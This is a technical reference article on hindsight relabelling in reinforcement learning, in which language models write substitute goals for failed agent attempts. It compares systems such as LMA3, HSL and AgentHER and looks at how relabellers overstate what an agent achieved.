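# Language-model hindsight relabelling of agent trajectories and the risk of generous descriptions

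## What hindsight relabelling is and how language changes it

Hindsight relabelling is a way of training an artificial agent on its own failed attempts. The training program replaces the agent's original goal with one that the attempt did reach, and the agent learns from the attempt as if it had been pursuing that goal. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error. In its original form, the substitute goal is a quantity, such as a position, that a program reads directly. In newer systems, a language model writes the substitute goal as a sentence. That sentence can be false, and training on it can teach the agent that it succeeded at something it never did.

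### A block on a table

Suppose an agent controls a robot arm, and its *goal* is to move a block to a point A on a table. The *state* is the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the block at a given moment. An *action* is a small movement of the arm, which changes the state. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, here −1 if the block is not at A and 0 if it is. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the agent learns by adjusting this rule to increase the total reward. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input along with the state, so the same policy can be used for A and for any other point on the table.

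An untrained arm almost never gets the block to A. Almost every attempt therefore earns a reward of −1 at every step, and the learning algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a toy task in which an agent must turn a string of *n* bits into a random target string by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm solved this task only up to *n* = 13. Encouraging the agent to explore more does not help when *n* is large, because there are too many possible strings to visit.

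Their remedy was to store each attempt twice. In an example with invented positions, the target A is 40 cm along the table and 10 cm across, and the block stops at B, 25 cm along and 30 cm across. The attempt fails because the block is 25 cm from A, and their pushing task required it to be within 7 cm.

1. The program stores every step of the attempt in a memory, the replay buffer, with the original goal A and a reward of −1 throughout.
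2. It stores the same steps again with B written in as the goal, and recomputes the rewards. They are still −1 while the block is travelling, but 0 once it is close to B.
3. The learning algorithm draws samples from both versions and updates the policy.

The second copy is valid evidence because the goal influenced which movements the arm chose but not how the block responded to them. The method requires only an "off-policy" algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

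With relabelling, the bit-flipping agent handled strings of up to 50 bits. On three tasks with a simulated arm (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up and placing a box), the learning algorithm solved all three almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best variant replayed each step using as goals four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same attempt, rather than only its final position.

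### Why the label is true

Nobody has to judge whether the block reached B. Andrychowicz and colleagues treat each goal $g$ as a test $f_g$ that returns 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for all others. For the block, the test is whether the distance between $g$ and the block's position is at most some tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$f_g(s) = 1 \text{ if } |g - s_{\text{object}}| \leq \epsilon, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

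They then assume a function $m$ that maps any state to a goal which that state satisfies, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$ for every $s$. For the block, $m(s)$ is $s_{\text{object}}$, the block's position. The distance in the test is then zero, which is within any tolerance, so the label is true for every state.

The guarantee depends on reading the state correctly. A physics simulator gives the exact position, whereas a camera on a real robot gives an estimate that is off by a centimetre or so. Engineers know how to bound this measurement error.

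### When the goal is a sentence

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instructed a physical robot arm to "put the green container in the bowl". Its policy at first never succeeded, and in one attempt the arm put a roll of tape in the bowl instead. Anyone watching could supply the right hindsight goal, the goal sentence written after the attempt, which is "put the tape in the bowl". But there is no obvious function that produces that sentence from camera images and joint angles.

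When goals are written in language, there is no ready-made way to map a state to the goal it satisfies. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*. First, several sentences fit the same state, since an arm holding a banana has satisfied both "lift a banana" and "lift something yellow". Second, nobody knows the mapping from states to sentences, whereas a goal defined as a block's position can be read directly from the state. Language can also express goals that no single target state captures, such as "fetch a ball that is not blue".

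One can keep the guarantee by writing the describer by hand, but then somebody has to list the goals it can recognise. In *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (2019), the "social partner" that comments on the agent's behaviour is a function that returns whichever goals from a hard-coded list the trajectory achieved. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) used the same method in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, in a two-dimensional world where a small grammar generates 256 achievable goals, such as "grasp red cat" and "grow green animal". The labels are sentences, but a program that knows each object's type and colour still computes them.

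*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) replaces the hand-written describer with a neural network. The agent moves around a grid containing ten objects, following instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". When the environment confirms a success, the program stores the final state and the instruction as a correct example, and the network learns from these examples to describe states in words. After 1,000 successes, the network starts writing substitute instructions for the failed attempts, and the agent trains on those attempts as successes too.

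At that point the network's accuracy was only about 18%. It rose to 78% over five million steps, partly because a better agent produced more successes and so more examples to learn from. The agent ended up nearly as good as one that had a perfect describer, while the same algorithm without relabelling stayed close to random. However, the label is now the network's prediction of what a correct describer would write, and it may be wrong.

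HIGhER could also produce only the kind of instruction that had already been rewarded, which was always to fetch some object. A general model pretrained on internet data does not have this limit and needs no successes to start from. Sumers and colleagues gave one such model, Flamingo, the last image from each of about 10,000 attempts and asked it what the object was. They put "Lift a" in front of each answer and retrained the agent on the resulting instructions. Its success rate at lifting a named object rose from 7.1% to 64.4%, compared with 97.9% when the labels came from the environment. In theory, their relabeller, the model that writes the hindsight goals, must meet the same condition as the function $m$ above, which is that the state satisfies the sentence. The definitions guarantee this for the block, but nothing enforces it for Flamingo, and only 54.7% of its labels contained the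 object's usual name.

Researchers have since applied the same technique to agents that use websites and software tools. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) describes an agent that compares seven suppliers and chooses one priced just above the cap. The agent failed its task but completed the comparison, so a language model can write a request that the comparison would have answered.

### Agents that set their own goals

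Relabelling helps an agent with a fixed task learn faster, but an *autotelic* agent, which sets and practises its own goals, has a more basic need for it.

In their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a compact representation paired with a function that measures progress towards it. In ordinary goal-conditioned learning, an engineer supplies both. An autotelic agent must develop both itself, without a list of what is possible in its world. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) study such agents in a text-based science game. They explain that the ideal objective would be to maximise performance over all goals, but the agent cannot compute this because the goals are not known in advance. It can only work on the goals it has discovered so far.

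An open-ended learner discovers new goals through descriptions of what it has already done. The agent acts, perhaps at random, a describer names the result, and that result joins the list of goals the agent can pursue on purpose. A hand-written describer can only lead the agent to goals its programmer thought of, which undermines the purpose of open-ended learning. A general language model can suggest goals beyond those. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) uses one in its LMA3 agent, which has no predefined goals.

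An autotelic agent is also more exposed to a bad label, because it may have no outside task. Xu and colleagues keep training their arm on the commanded task, with a human scoring each attempt on the physical robot, so a false hindsight goal competes with an outside signal. If the describer credits an autotelic agent with a skill it lacks, that skill goes on the list, and there may be no outside reward to correct the error.

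### What makes a description generous

Teodorescu and colleagues print a short trajectory that is useful here. The agent is in a kitchen. The opening text lists, among much else, an empty glass cup on the table and "a stove, which is turned off". The agent picks up the cup, moves it to the sink, turns on the sink, looks, and finds that the cup contains water. Then it moves the cup to the stove, and the record ends. Here are three labels for it, written for illustration:

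| Label | Hindsight goal | How it compares with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Fill the glass cup with water and put it on the stove" | The record supports every part |
| Stingy | "Pick up the glass cup" | True, but leaves out most of what happened |
| Generous | "Heat a cup of water on the stove" | The stove is off, and nothing indicates that the water got warmer |

The generous label is easy to write because people put water on stoves to heat it, and a reader assumes the heating without noticing. The label is also harmful, because boiling water is one of the two hard tasks around which the study built its goals. An agent trained on this label gets credit towards boiling water for setting a cup down on a cold stove.

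Ding considers a hindsight goal valid only if the observations support every factual claim it implies and, as a procedural check, two language-model judges accept it. A generous description breaks the first requirement by implying that the agent accomplished more than the trajectory supports. Descriptions are judged against the record, so even a true one can be generous. If a web agent presses "submit" and the record stops before any confirmation appears, "place the order" is generous even if the order went through.

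Random errors, unlike generous ones, don't consistently overstate what the agent did. "Fill the bowl with water and put it on the stove" names the wrong vessel but doesn't make the agent seem more capable than it was. Agents can learn despite many such errors. Cideron and colleagues corrupted a perfect describer's instructions by swapping each of four attributes (shade, size, colour, type) with a fixed probability. At 50% per attribute, only about one instruction in sixteen is entirely correct (0.5⁴, a calculation made for this reference), yet the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. This may be partly because an object in that world can be identified by only 1.7 attributes on average. The more likely general reason is that random swaps produce many different errors, so the right word still appears with the right object more often than any particular wrong one. Generous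 errors may be more consistent. If a relabeller writes "heat" every time a cup lands on a cold stove, the agent repeatedly sees the same false pairing, and the swapping experiment doesn't show that agents can tolerate this.

The kind of labelling error can matter more than the number of errors. When Sumers and colleagues gave Flamingo worked examples, the share of labels with the correct object name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the retrained agent's score fell from 64.4% to 52.9%. Without the examples, most of Flamingo's wrong labels had nothing to do with the ten test objects and did little harm. When given examples, it guessed, and its wrong labels gave one test object the name of another. These errors are not generous either, but they show that a relabeller's accuracy is a poor guide to how its errors will affect the agent.

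A stingy label leaves things out, but what it includes is still true. Omissions can even help. Teodorescu and colleagues found that their agent did better with a selective describer than with an exhaustive one, which filled the replay buffer with detailed goals and crowded out harder discoveries. Omissions do harm when the training program counts unmentioned goals as failures. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool*, if the social partner doesn't mention a goal the agent already knows, the agent counts that goal as not achieved. When the agent did achieve it, the incomplete description produces a false negative. Colas and colleagues tested a partner that left things out and one that was sometimes absent, but they kept the descriptions accurate, so their results don't show how false praise would affect the agent.

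Some descriptions are true but worthless. In the science game, a goal counts as reached if its words appear in the description of the room, and "the agent" always appears there. An agent that practises this goal succeeds every time and learns nothing. A check for truth will accept this label, so removing it takes a check for whether the goal is interesting. But that second check may well accept "heat a cup of water on the stove" even when it is false, because it sounds like something an agent in a kitchen should learn.

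## Asking a language model what the agent achieved

The designer of a relabeller's prompt decides what part of the record the model reads, which goals it may name and how many, and whether it can answer that the agent achieved nothing. These choices are likely to affect how generous the labels are. Researchers have tested only a few of them by experiment, so the effects of the rest have to be inferred from the published prompts.

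### How LMA3 finds its goals

Colas and colleagues built LMA3, an agent without predefined goals. It practises in a text-based kitchen with seven ingredients, four tools and seven pieces of furniture. An episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step the agent picks one of roughly 30 to 50 available commands, such as opening the fridge or slicing a potato. The language model is gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of early 2023. Far stronger models have since replaced it, so LMA3 is relevant today for its design rather than its labelling error rate.

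A typical episode runs as follows.

1. The language model reads the previous trajectory and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It proposes a new goal and breaks it into two to four goals from the list. A meal of fried potato and roasted apple, for instance, becomes frying the potato, cooking the apple and putting both on a chair.
2. The agent replays the action sequences it has stored for those smaller goals, then takes random actions.
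3. The model, now used as a relabeller, reads the new trajectory and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it first completed each one. The goal from step 1 plays no part here.
4. In a separate call, the model judges whether the trajectory achieved the proposed goal, the smaller goals and each goal on the relabeller's list.
5. The program stores the actions up to the completion step as a way of reaching that goal, and keeps only the shortest sequence it has for each.

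During the first 4,000 of 10,000 episodes, the agent skips step 1 and practises only goals from the relabeller's lists. Later, the goal generator combines these descriptions into larger goals, so one false description can end up in many goals.

### Asking for impressive goals

Colas and colleagues present the trajectory to the language model as a video game and ask for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" that the player achieved. They ask for these because most of what happens in a 25-step episode is trivial, and an agent that only learns to open drawers won't become very capable.

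However, the model now has to find goals that are both achieved and impressive. These demands can conflict only when the record is unclear. For example, if a cup of water is sitting on a cold stove, "heat a cup of water" is more impressive than the accurate answer, "put the cup on the stove". The prompt doesn't warn the model against guessing.

The relabeller's temperature, which controls how often the model picks words other than the most likely ones, may make this worse. Colas and colleagues set it to 0.9 for the relabeller and to 0 for the call that judges success. A high temperature produces more varied goals, which an open-ended learner needs, but it probably also produces more claims with little support in the record. They did not compare settings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

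The worked examples in the prompt also tend to be generous. In one, the player slices a pepper, cooks an onion, a carrot and the pepper, and leaves the room. The model answer describes this as showing "time-extended commitment to prepare a recipe", although the record shows some cooking but no recipe. Some of the goals LMA3 later collected are similarly generous, such as "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish". A record of actions can show which potatoes went into the dish, but not what the agent was aiming for.

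The same wording can also produce stingy labels. To test the agents, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 ordinary goals, such as slicing a yellow potato, and a program that detects each one exactly. The program found that the action sequences the agents had stored achieved nearly all of these goals. The agents had scored lower when they relied on their own labels, because the relabeller had sometimes described something other than the goal they achieved.

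### What examples do to the labels

Colas and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt with different example goals. In the simpler version, each goal describes one action on one object, such as "roast a white onion". The other version pairs the same example trajectories with more abstract goals, such as "slice and cook an orange ingredient", "use the oven for the second time" and "open three containers". They call this change "human advice".

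The abstract examples produced a lasting increase in the diversity of goals. The full system wrote around 9,000 distinct descriptions in 10,000 episodes. More of its goals combined several actions or specified how many to perform, and slightly more used category words like "ingredient". Diversity fell sharply when the model was not asked to reason before answering.

To measure diversity, they borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species. Each goal belongs to the "species" of its first word, usually a verb, and $p_s$ is the share of goals that start with the verb $s$:

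$$D^q = \Big(\sum_s p_s^q\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

With $q = 0$, this is the number of different verbs. As $q$ approaches 1, rare verbs contribute less. In an example calculated for this reference, half of the goals start with "cook" and a quarter each with "cut" and "open", so $D^0$ is 3 and $D^1$ is about 2.8.

This formula measures variety in wording, so "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two species, as Colas and colleagues acknowledge. A false goal that gets past the judging call adds as much diversity as a true one. They compared the judging call with human labels, but did not do the same for the relabeller or measure whether the abstract examples changed the accuracy of its labels.

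There are reasons to expect either result. A goal with several parts is correct only if every part is. If each part is independently right 95% of the time, a three-part goal is right only about 86% of the time (0.95³, calculated for this reference with an invented error rate). Category words have the opposite effect, because "cook an ingredient" is true whenever "roast a white onion" is. Abstract verbs seem the riskiest. Colas and colleagues say their relabeller can express "hide an object", and a model could easily write this when the agent has only put an apple in a cupboard.

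Sumers and colleagues measured how examples affect accuracy in the experiment described earlier, where Flamingo's labels improved but the retrained agent got worse. The examples also made Flamingo's confidence a better guide to whether it was right. When the researchers discarded the half of the labels with the lowest confidence, the agent trained with examples rose from 52.9% to 78.6%, while the agent trained without examples rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%. So examples can help if the designer is willing to discard a lot of labels.

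Sumers and colleagues then tested whether the accuracy or the precision of the labels better predicted success on each object. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, and precision is the share that are correct among labels naming one of the objects in the task. Precision had nearly ten times the effect of accuracy. The analysis has only 40 data points (ten objects under four labelling schemes), but it fits the idea that a confident wrong label does more harm than an irrelevant one.

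### Open or fixed goals

LMA3's relabeller can write any goal. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach in a method called Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), where the relabeller's prompt describes the kinds of goal that count. The relabeller, Llama-3.3-70B, reads the attempts of a much smaller agent. The table compares these two relabellers with Flamingo and Ding's AgentHER.

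| System | What the relabeller reads | Goals it may write | How many | If the agent achieved nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMA3 | The full text record | Any | Up to ten | The prompt makes no provision |
| HSL, household tasks | The full text record | Six templates | Every goal achieved | The model may report no goals |
| AgentHER | A summary and the original request | Any that match the original in style and complexity | One | The model can mark its own goal as invalid |
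| Flamingo | The last image | One chosen aspect of the object | One | The program discards the attempt beforehand |

HSL's main test is ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The prompt gives six templates and lists the steps that each one requires. A record matches "put a hot mug in the cabinet", for example, only if the agent picked up the mug, heated it in a microwave and then put it in the cabinet. Before comparing the record with the templates, the model has to go through it one step at a time and write down where the agent is, what it is carrying and whether the observation shows that the last action had any effect. These instructions would probably have prevented "heat a cup of water on the stove", because the model would have had to point to the step where the heating happened.

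The prompt for WebShop, a simulated online shop, is similarly strict and allows the model to report a successful purchase only if the observations confirm that the final purchase action took effect. This rule covers the web agent that presses "submit" just before the record stops. In PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting task, the game's text shows which item the agent made, so Li and colleagues use a program to read it and the language model only to work out which recipe the agent used.

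A fixed list limits the agent to learning the kinds of goal on it. Li and colleagues admit that open-world environments may not come with such a list, and suggest deriving one from a collection of user instructions. That could work for an assistant with real users, but an autotelic agent would then get its goals from other people instead of setting its own.

A fixed list of templates may also lead the model to label a near miss as a success at the closest one. Li and colleagues found that 90% of the labels they checked were correct, but in one example they print, the agent only cooled a tomato and was credited with putting a cool tomato in the fridge. The template had no version for cooling an object and doing nothing more with it.

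A short list of options also does not guarantee accuracy. Sumers and colleagues gave a different vision model, OWL-ViT, the names of all ten objects in their task and used its most confident detection as the label. The label was correct for 7.2% of 300 trajectories, compared with 54.8% for Flamingo, which had no list. OWL-ViT worked normally on real photographs, so Sumers and colleagues suspect that the simulated graphics caused its errors.

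### One goal, every goal or none

Li and colleagues ask for every goal the agent achieved, even when it also completed its assigned task. They write the relabeller as a function

$$\{I'_1, \dots, I'_K\} = M(\tau, o^*), \quad K \geq 0$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $o^*$ is the final observation and each $I'$ is a goal. In one of their examples, the agent's instruction is to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It puts a mug in the fridge and never gets to the cabinet, so the relabeller returns a single goal, "put a mug on a fridge". The training program then uses the part of the trajectory up to the step at which the agent achieved that goal.

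To see whether this helps, they tested a version that labels only failed attempts and gives each one only its final goal. Starting from 800 of the benchmark's own demonstrations, this version completed 79.3% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 85.0% for the full method and 62.9% without relabelling. With the full set of over 3,200 demonstrations, it completed 75.7%, compared with 93.6% for the full method and 82.1% without relabelling.

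This is a large difference, but the experiment changes two things at once, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of asking for many goals instead of one. The weaker version has fewer labels per trajectory and also ignores every successful trajectory. Li and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the second change, since a well-trained agent fails less often and leaves fewer failures to relabel.

Asking for every goal also brings in many easy ones. In HSL's relabelled data, simple "put" goals appeared about twice as often as goals to put two objects in the same place, although the two kinds were about equally common in the original tasks. This happens because an agent that fails to place two objects has often placed one.

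LMA3's limit of ten has a different weakness, which is that the prompt gives the model little encouragement to stop once it has listed the real achievements. An episode of mostly random actions may contain only one or two things worth naming, but the example answers in the prompt always contain at least four goals. The simplest version of the prompt also ends with the word "Answer" and a dash, so the model begins its reply inside a list.

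HSL's household prompt allows for "multiple goals or none", but this safeguard has a flaw. If the agent achieved nothing, the model must still fill the "Final goal" field with a brief description of what the agent did. Li and colleagues say they discard such trajectories, so their program has to detect that this text isn't a goal.

AgentHER lets the relabeller mark its own goal as invalid and report low confidence. The program then prompts it again, for up to three attempts in total, and raises the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 for the retries. Retrying recovers some usable trajectories, but it also gives the model more chances to produce an acceptable-sounding goal for a trajectory that achieved nothing.

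AgentHER rejects most of its discarded trajectories before relabelling, in a separate stage that removes those with no useful observations or with serious reasoning errors. When Ding removed this stage and sent every trajectory to the relabeller, the share of accepted labels that human annotators judged invalid rose from 2.9% to 7.5%. The trained agent's success rate on unseen web tasks fell from 26.5% to 23.8%. This is the most direct evidence available that some trajectories are better left unlabelled.

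Flamingo cannot indicate that the agent did nothing, because the question is always about "this object". This mattered little for Sumers and colleagues, because the agent failed to lift anything in only about 3% of attempts and they discarded those. Their program also supplies the words "Lift a", so the verb is true of every remaining attempt whatever the model writes, which limits how generous the label can be.

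### The full record, a summary or a single image

Web and tool-use records can be long and full of irrelevant text, so AgentHER condenses them before relabelling. It first prompts a model to summarise what the agent achieved, regardless of the original goal, with instructions to be "STRICTLY factual" and not to "infer or extrapolate". The model returns a list of achievements and a list of key observations.

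The second prompt casts the model as a "creative prompt engineer" and asks for a new user request that makes the trajectory a "PERFECT, SUCCESSFUL execution". The request must sound natural, and the trajectory must satisfy every assertion in it. Separating the summary from the request makes sense, because the model that establishes the facts isn't asked to make the trajectory look successful, and the model that writes the request starts from a list of facts. But the second model receives only the summary and the original request, so it can't check its new request against the trajectory and may repeat a mistake in the summary. The verifier, a different model that reads the full trajectory, must then catch the mistake.

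The quality of the summary matters. When Ding replaced the summarising model with a simple rule that treats every substantial observation as an achievement, the share of accepted labels that were invalid rose from 2.9% to 6.0%, and the agent's success rate fell from 26.5% to 24.6%.

The second prompt also requires the new request to be as complex as the original, to avoid trivial training data. But an agent that failed at a complicated task has often achieved something simpler, and an accurate description of that will be simpler too. The requirement therefore makes the model more likely to overstate what the agent achieved.

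One of Ding's own worked examples shows how information that the agent merely saw can turn into something it achieved. A user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, asks for all their open issues that have had no update in the last 30 days, with labels. The agent opens a page that lists 11 open issues. It applies a filter, which returns the eight with recent updates, and then reports that there are eight open issues and that none are stale. (Eleven minus eight leaves three, so the agent seems to have got the original question wrong as well. This is an inference made for this reference.)

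The relabeller's new request is to list all the user's open issues with their labels and dates, and the system's two judges accept it. The page contained such a list, but the agent answered with only a count, which was wrong. An agent trained on this pair would learn that "eight open issues, all recent" is a perfect reply to a request for a list. The summarising prompt makes this mistake easy because it includes "information gathered" among the things the model should look for.

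Ding's other example has a similar weakness. The original request was for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that has a vegan menu and stays open late on Sundays. The new request drops the star and the late hours, which is what hindsight relabelling is for, but it also requires the restaurant to be the "best-rated" of its kind. The judges' printed explanation includes a rating of at least 4.5, which doesn't establish that no other restaurant scored higher.

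Flamingo receives only the last image and a question about one aspect of it, which is even less information than a summary. Changing the question is an easy way to steer its descriptions. Sumers and colleagues used the same 10,000 attempts, with five objects in random colours, to train two agents. They relabelled the attempts by asking Flamingo "What is this object?" for one agent and asking about the object's colour for the other. The first agent succeeded on 83.0% of tasks that named an object and the second on 80.6% of tasks that named a colour, compared with under 20% before retraining.

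Even a narrow question can produce unhelpful labels if the model applies its terms differently from the designers. When asked whether an object was food or a toy, Flamingo labelled almost everything a toy. This is defensible, since a computer-rendered carrot does look like a toy carrot, but the labels were useless for teaching the agent what food is. The agent reached only 60.8% on a task where chance is about 50%. Giving Flamingo twelve example images, three each of two foods and two toys, raised this to 82.8%, mainly by showing it what the designers meant.

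The final image is enough to judge "lift a banana" but wouldn't be enough for "heat a cup of water", because a cup on a stove looks much the same whether or not the stove was on a minute earlier. Sumers and colleagues chose a task that can be judged from the final image, and they suggest using image pairs or whole videos for tasks that take longer.

### Is describing easier than acting?

All of these systems rely on a language model to describe behaviour that the agent couldn't produce reliably. Li and colleagues argue that describing a trajectory should be easier than carrying out the task. An agent has to predict what its actions will do in an environment it only partly sees, while a relabeller reads the record afterwards, when the observations already show what each action did.

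When prompted to do the household tasks itself, Llama-3.3-70B completed only 33.6% in familiar rooms and 20.9% in new ones. With Llama as the relabeller instead, the small agent completed 93.6% and 96.3%, averaged over three training runs.

This comparison unfairly favours the small agent, because it also trained on more than 3,200 demonstrations. With those demonstrations and no relabelling, it averaged 79.5% and 75.9%, so most of the gap doesn't come from relabelling.

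Two other baselines in the same study are a better test, since both add the large model's help to the same demonstrations. In one, the small agent learns from the large model's actions, which gave averages of 80.7% in familiar rooms and 79.9% in new ones. In the other, called BAGEL, the large model labels and filters a fixed set of the small agent's attempts, which gave 88.1% and 87.1%. BAGEL scored about seven points higher in both kinds of room, although results varied a good deal between runs. HSL's further gain probably comes partly from collecting and labelling new attempts throughout training. So the large model was more useful for describing attempts than for acting, but the difference was much smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

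The second piece of evidence is that 90% of the relabeller's goals were correct, far above the large model's success rate at the tasks. These figures measure different things, because the acting model has to complete whatever task it gets, while the relabeller chooses which goals to name and can skip a trajectory altogether. Acting also requires many correct decisions in a row. A model that makes the right choice 97% of the time and can't recover from a wrong one would complete a 40-step task only about 30% of the time (0.97⁴⁰, a calculation made for this reference). A fairer test would use one model and one set of assigned goals, and compare how often the model completes them with how often it can tell from a record whether another agent did.

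The argument also depends on the observations showing what happened. ALFWorld's do so clearly, in sentences such as "You cool the tomato 1 using the fridge 1", which are already close to the wording of a goal. But the kitchen record with the cup never mentions the temperature of the water, so hindsight doesn't help. In Sumers and colleagues' experiment, describing was arguably the hard part. The original agent lifted some object in about 97% of its attempts, while Flamingo gave the object's usual name only about half the time.

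Mistakes in describing are harder to notice than mistakes in acting, even where describing is the easier task. When an agent tries to put a mug in a closed fridge, the next observation shows that the action failed, but the environment gives no such feedback when a relabeller wrongly writes that the mug is in the fridge.

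## Recognising a generous description

A generous description usually sounds reasonable, so recognising one requires looking for an observation that supports each claim. The published prompts and labels show several kinds of overclaiming, and each kind needs a different check.

### Part of a goal counted as the whole

Li and colleagues print the last three steps of a household trajectory that their relabeller got wrong:

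| Step | Action | What the agent observed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Take the tomato from the countertop | It picked up the tomato |
| 31 | Go to the fridge | The fridge was open, with a plate and a potato inside |
| 32 | Cool the tomato with the fridge | It cooled the tomato |

The relabeller gave the trajectory the goal "put a cool tomato in fridge". In ALFWorld, cooling an object and putting it somewhere are separate commands, and the trajectory ends before the agent gives the command to put the tomato in the fridge. In a correctly labelled trajectory from the same study, the agent cleans a cloth at the sink and then puts it in the toilet, so observations support both parts of the goal "put a clean cloth in toilet".

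The test is to split the goal into parts and look for an observation that supports each one. Step 32 supports "cool", but no observation supports "in fridge". The relabeller's running list of what the agent was carrying should also still have included the tomato.

The prompt may partly explain the mistake. It describes the cooling task as going to a fridge, putting the object inside and cooling it, and then placing it somewhere. A model that took this literally could conclude that a cooled tomato must already be in the fridge. In a second request, the same model had to decide whether each step was relevant to the goal. It reasonably marked all three as relevant, but it was not asked whether a step was missing.

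### Success dated too early

A description can be true of a whole trajectory but false at the step the relabeller gives for it. The prompt for LMA3's relabeller includes an example trajectory in which the player picks up a yellow potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the example answer is "cut a yellow potato (Step 84)". The version of the prompt with more abstract goals repeats the error. Its reasoning puts the cut at step 85, but its answer gives step 84 for "find a knife and use it to cut a potato".

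An error of one step matters here because LMA3 reuses the actions up to the step the relabeller states. If the relabeller made the same mistake on a real trajectory and the program used that step, the stored actions would end with an uncut potato in the agent's hand. They would also replace a correct sequence one step longer, because LMA3 would keep the shorter one. A checker can catch the error by hiding everything after the stated step and asking whether the agent has achieved the goal yet. The prompt for LMA3's separate judging call gives the correct step for the same cut, so that call might catch the error.

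Other mistakes in Colas and colleagues' examples aren't generous. The player roasts an onion at step 53, but one answer dates this to step 55, and another puts the discovery of the pantry two steps late. Dating an achievement too late does less damage, because the stored sequence still includes the achievement, along with some useless actions. One example goal, "cook an onion first then cut a bell pepper", gets the order wrong, since the player cut the pepper first.

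### Intentions read into behaviour

Colas and colleagues' example answer describes the trajectory with the onion as showing "time-extended commitment". The observations support "cook three vegetables" but not a claim about commitment. LMA3's agents choose many of their actions at random, so a run of related actions could easily be a coincidence.

The potato example has a milder case. Its reasoning includes the claim that the agent "searched for a knife", but the record shows only that the agent opened a cupboard, then opened a drawer that had a knife in it, and took the knife.

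A checker can ask whether an agent acting at random could have produced the same record. If so, the record doesn't support any words about purpose, and the description should leave them out. Such words can also excuse a failure. If an agent uses only two of the three kinds of potato, a lenient reader could still credit it with LMA3's goal of aiming to use all three.

### Verbs that almost any record satisfies

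Some verbs have no clear finishing point. Another of LMA3's goals was "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer". The second half makes the goal easy to check. Without it, almost any record would satisfy the goal. Suppose an agent takes a knife from a drawer, slices a potato on the counter and puts the knife back (a record invented for this reference). Readers could disagree about whether this is tidying up, because the knife is where it belongs but there is now a sliced potato on the counter.

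The test for a generous description is to state, before reading the record, what would count as failure. For "put the knife in the drawer", the answer is obvious. For "tidy up the kitchen", somebody has to define a tidy kitchen first, or the relabeller will set the standard again for each trajectory.

People sometimes disagree about whether an agent achieved even a concrete goal. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked experts to label 1,302 attempts by web agents. When a second expert labelled some of them, the two agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators judging phone agents agreed 88.4% of the time on average. Agreement would presumably be lower for vaguer goals.

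### The agent's own account taken as evidence

Web and tool-use agents often explain their reasoning as they work and finish with a reply to the user. A relabeller can mistake either for evidence of what the agent did. In another invented record, an agent writes "I have filtered the list to show open issues only", but the next page shows the same list as before. "Filter the list of issues" would be a generous description based entirely on the agent's claim.

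*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a web agent gave an answer that nothing in its trajectory supported, and the model checking its work accepted the answer.

A checker can expose this error by deleting everything the agent wrote and judging the attempt again. If the task was to answer a question, the checker has to keep the reply but match each fact in it to an observation. Some judges are designed in a way that makes the error more likely. One that Lù and colleagues tested reads all of the agent's thoughts and actions but only the final state of the browser, so it has little evidence of what happened on earlier pages except the agent's own account.

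### How many labels were wrong

Li and colleagues drew 200 relabelled trajectories at random and checked the labels by hand. They found 180 correct, or 90%. The true share of correct labels could plausibly be from 85% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval calculated for this reference).

They also chart accuracy for each type of goal, but a sample of 200 is small for the rarer types. Goals of examining an object under a lamp make up less than 5% of the relabelled data, so a random sample would contain fewer than about ten of them. With ten labels, one more error would lower the accuracy for that type by ten percentage points.

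At most 20 of the 200 labels in the audit were generous. The paper doesn't establish how many were, because Li and colleagues print only the tomato example and don't sort the other errors by kind. Some of those may name the wrong object. The audit also covers only the goals that the relabeller wrote down, so it doesn't count achievements that the relabeller missed.

### Do language models lean towards generosity?

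Carelessness alone could produce 20 wrong labels in 200. To tell bias from carelessness, one needs to know the share of failed attempts that a judge accepts (its false positive rate) and the share of successful attempts that it rejects (its false negative rate). Counting the errors isn't enough, because agents usually fail more often than they succeed, so a judge with equal rates would still make more false positives than false negatives.

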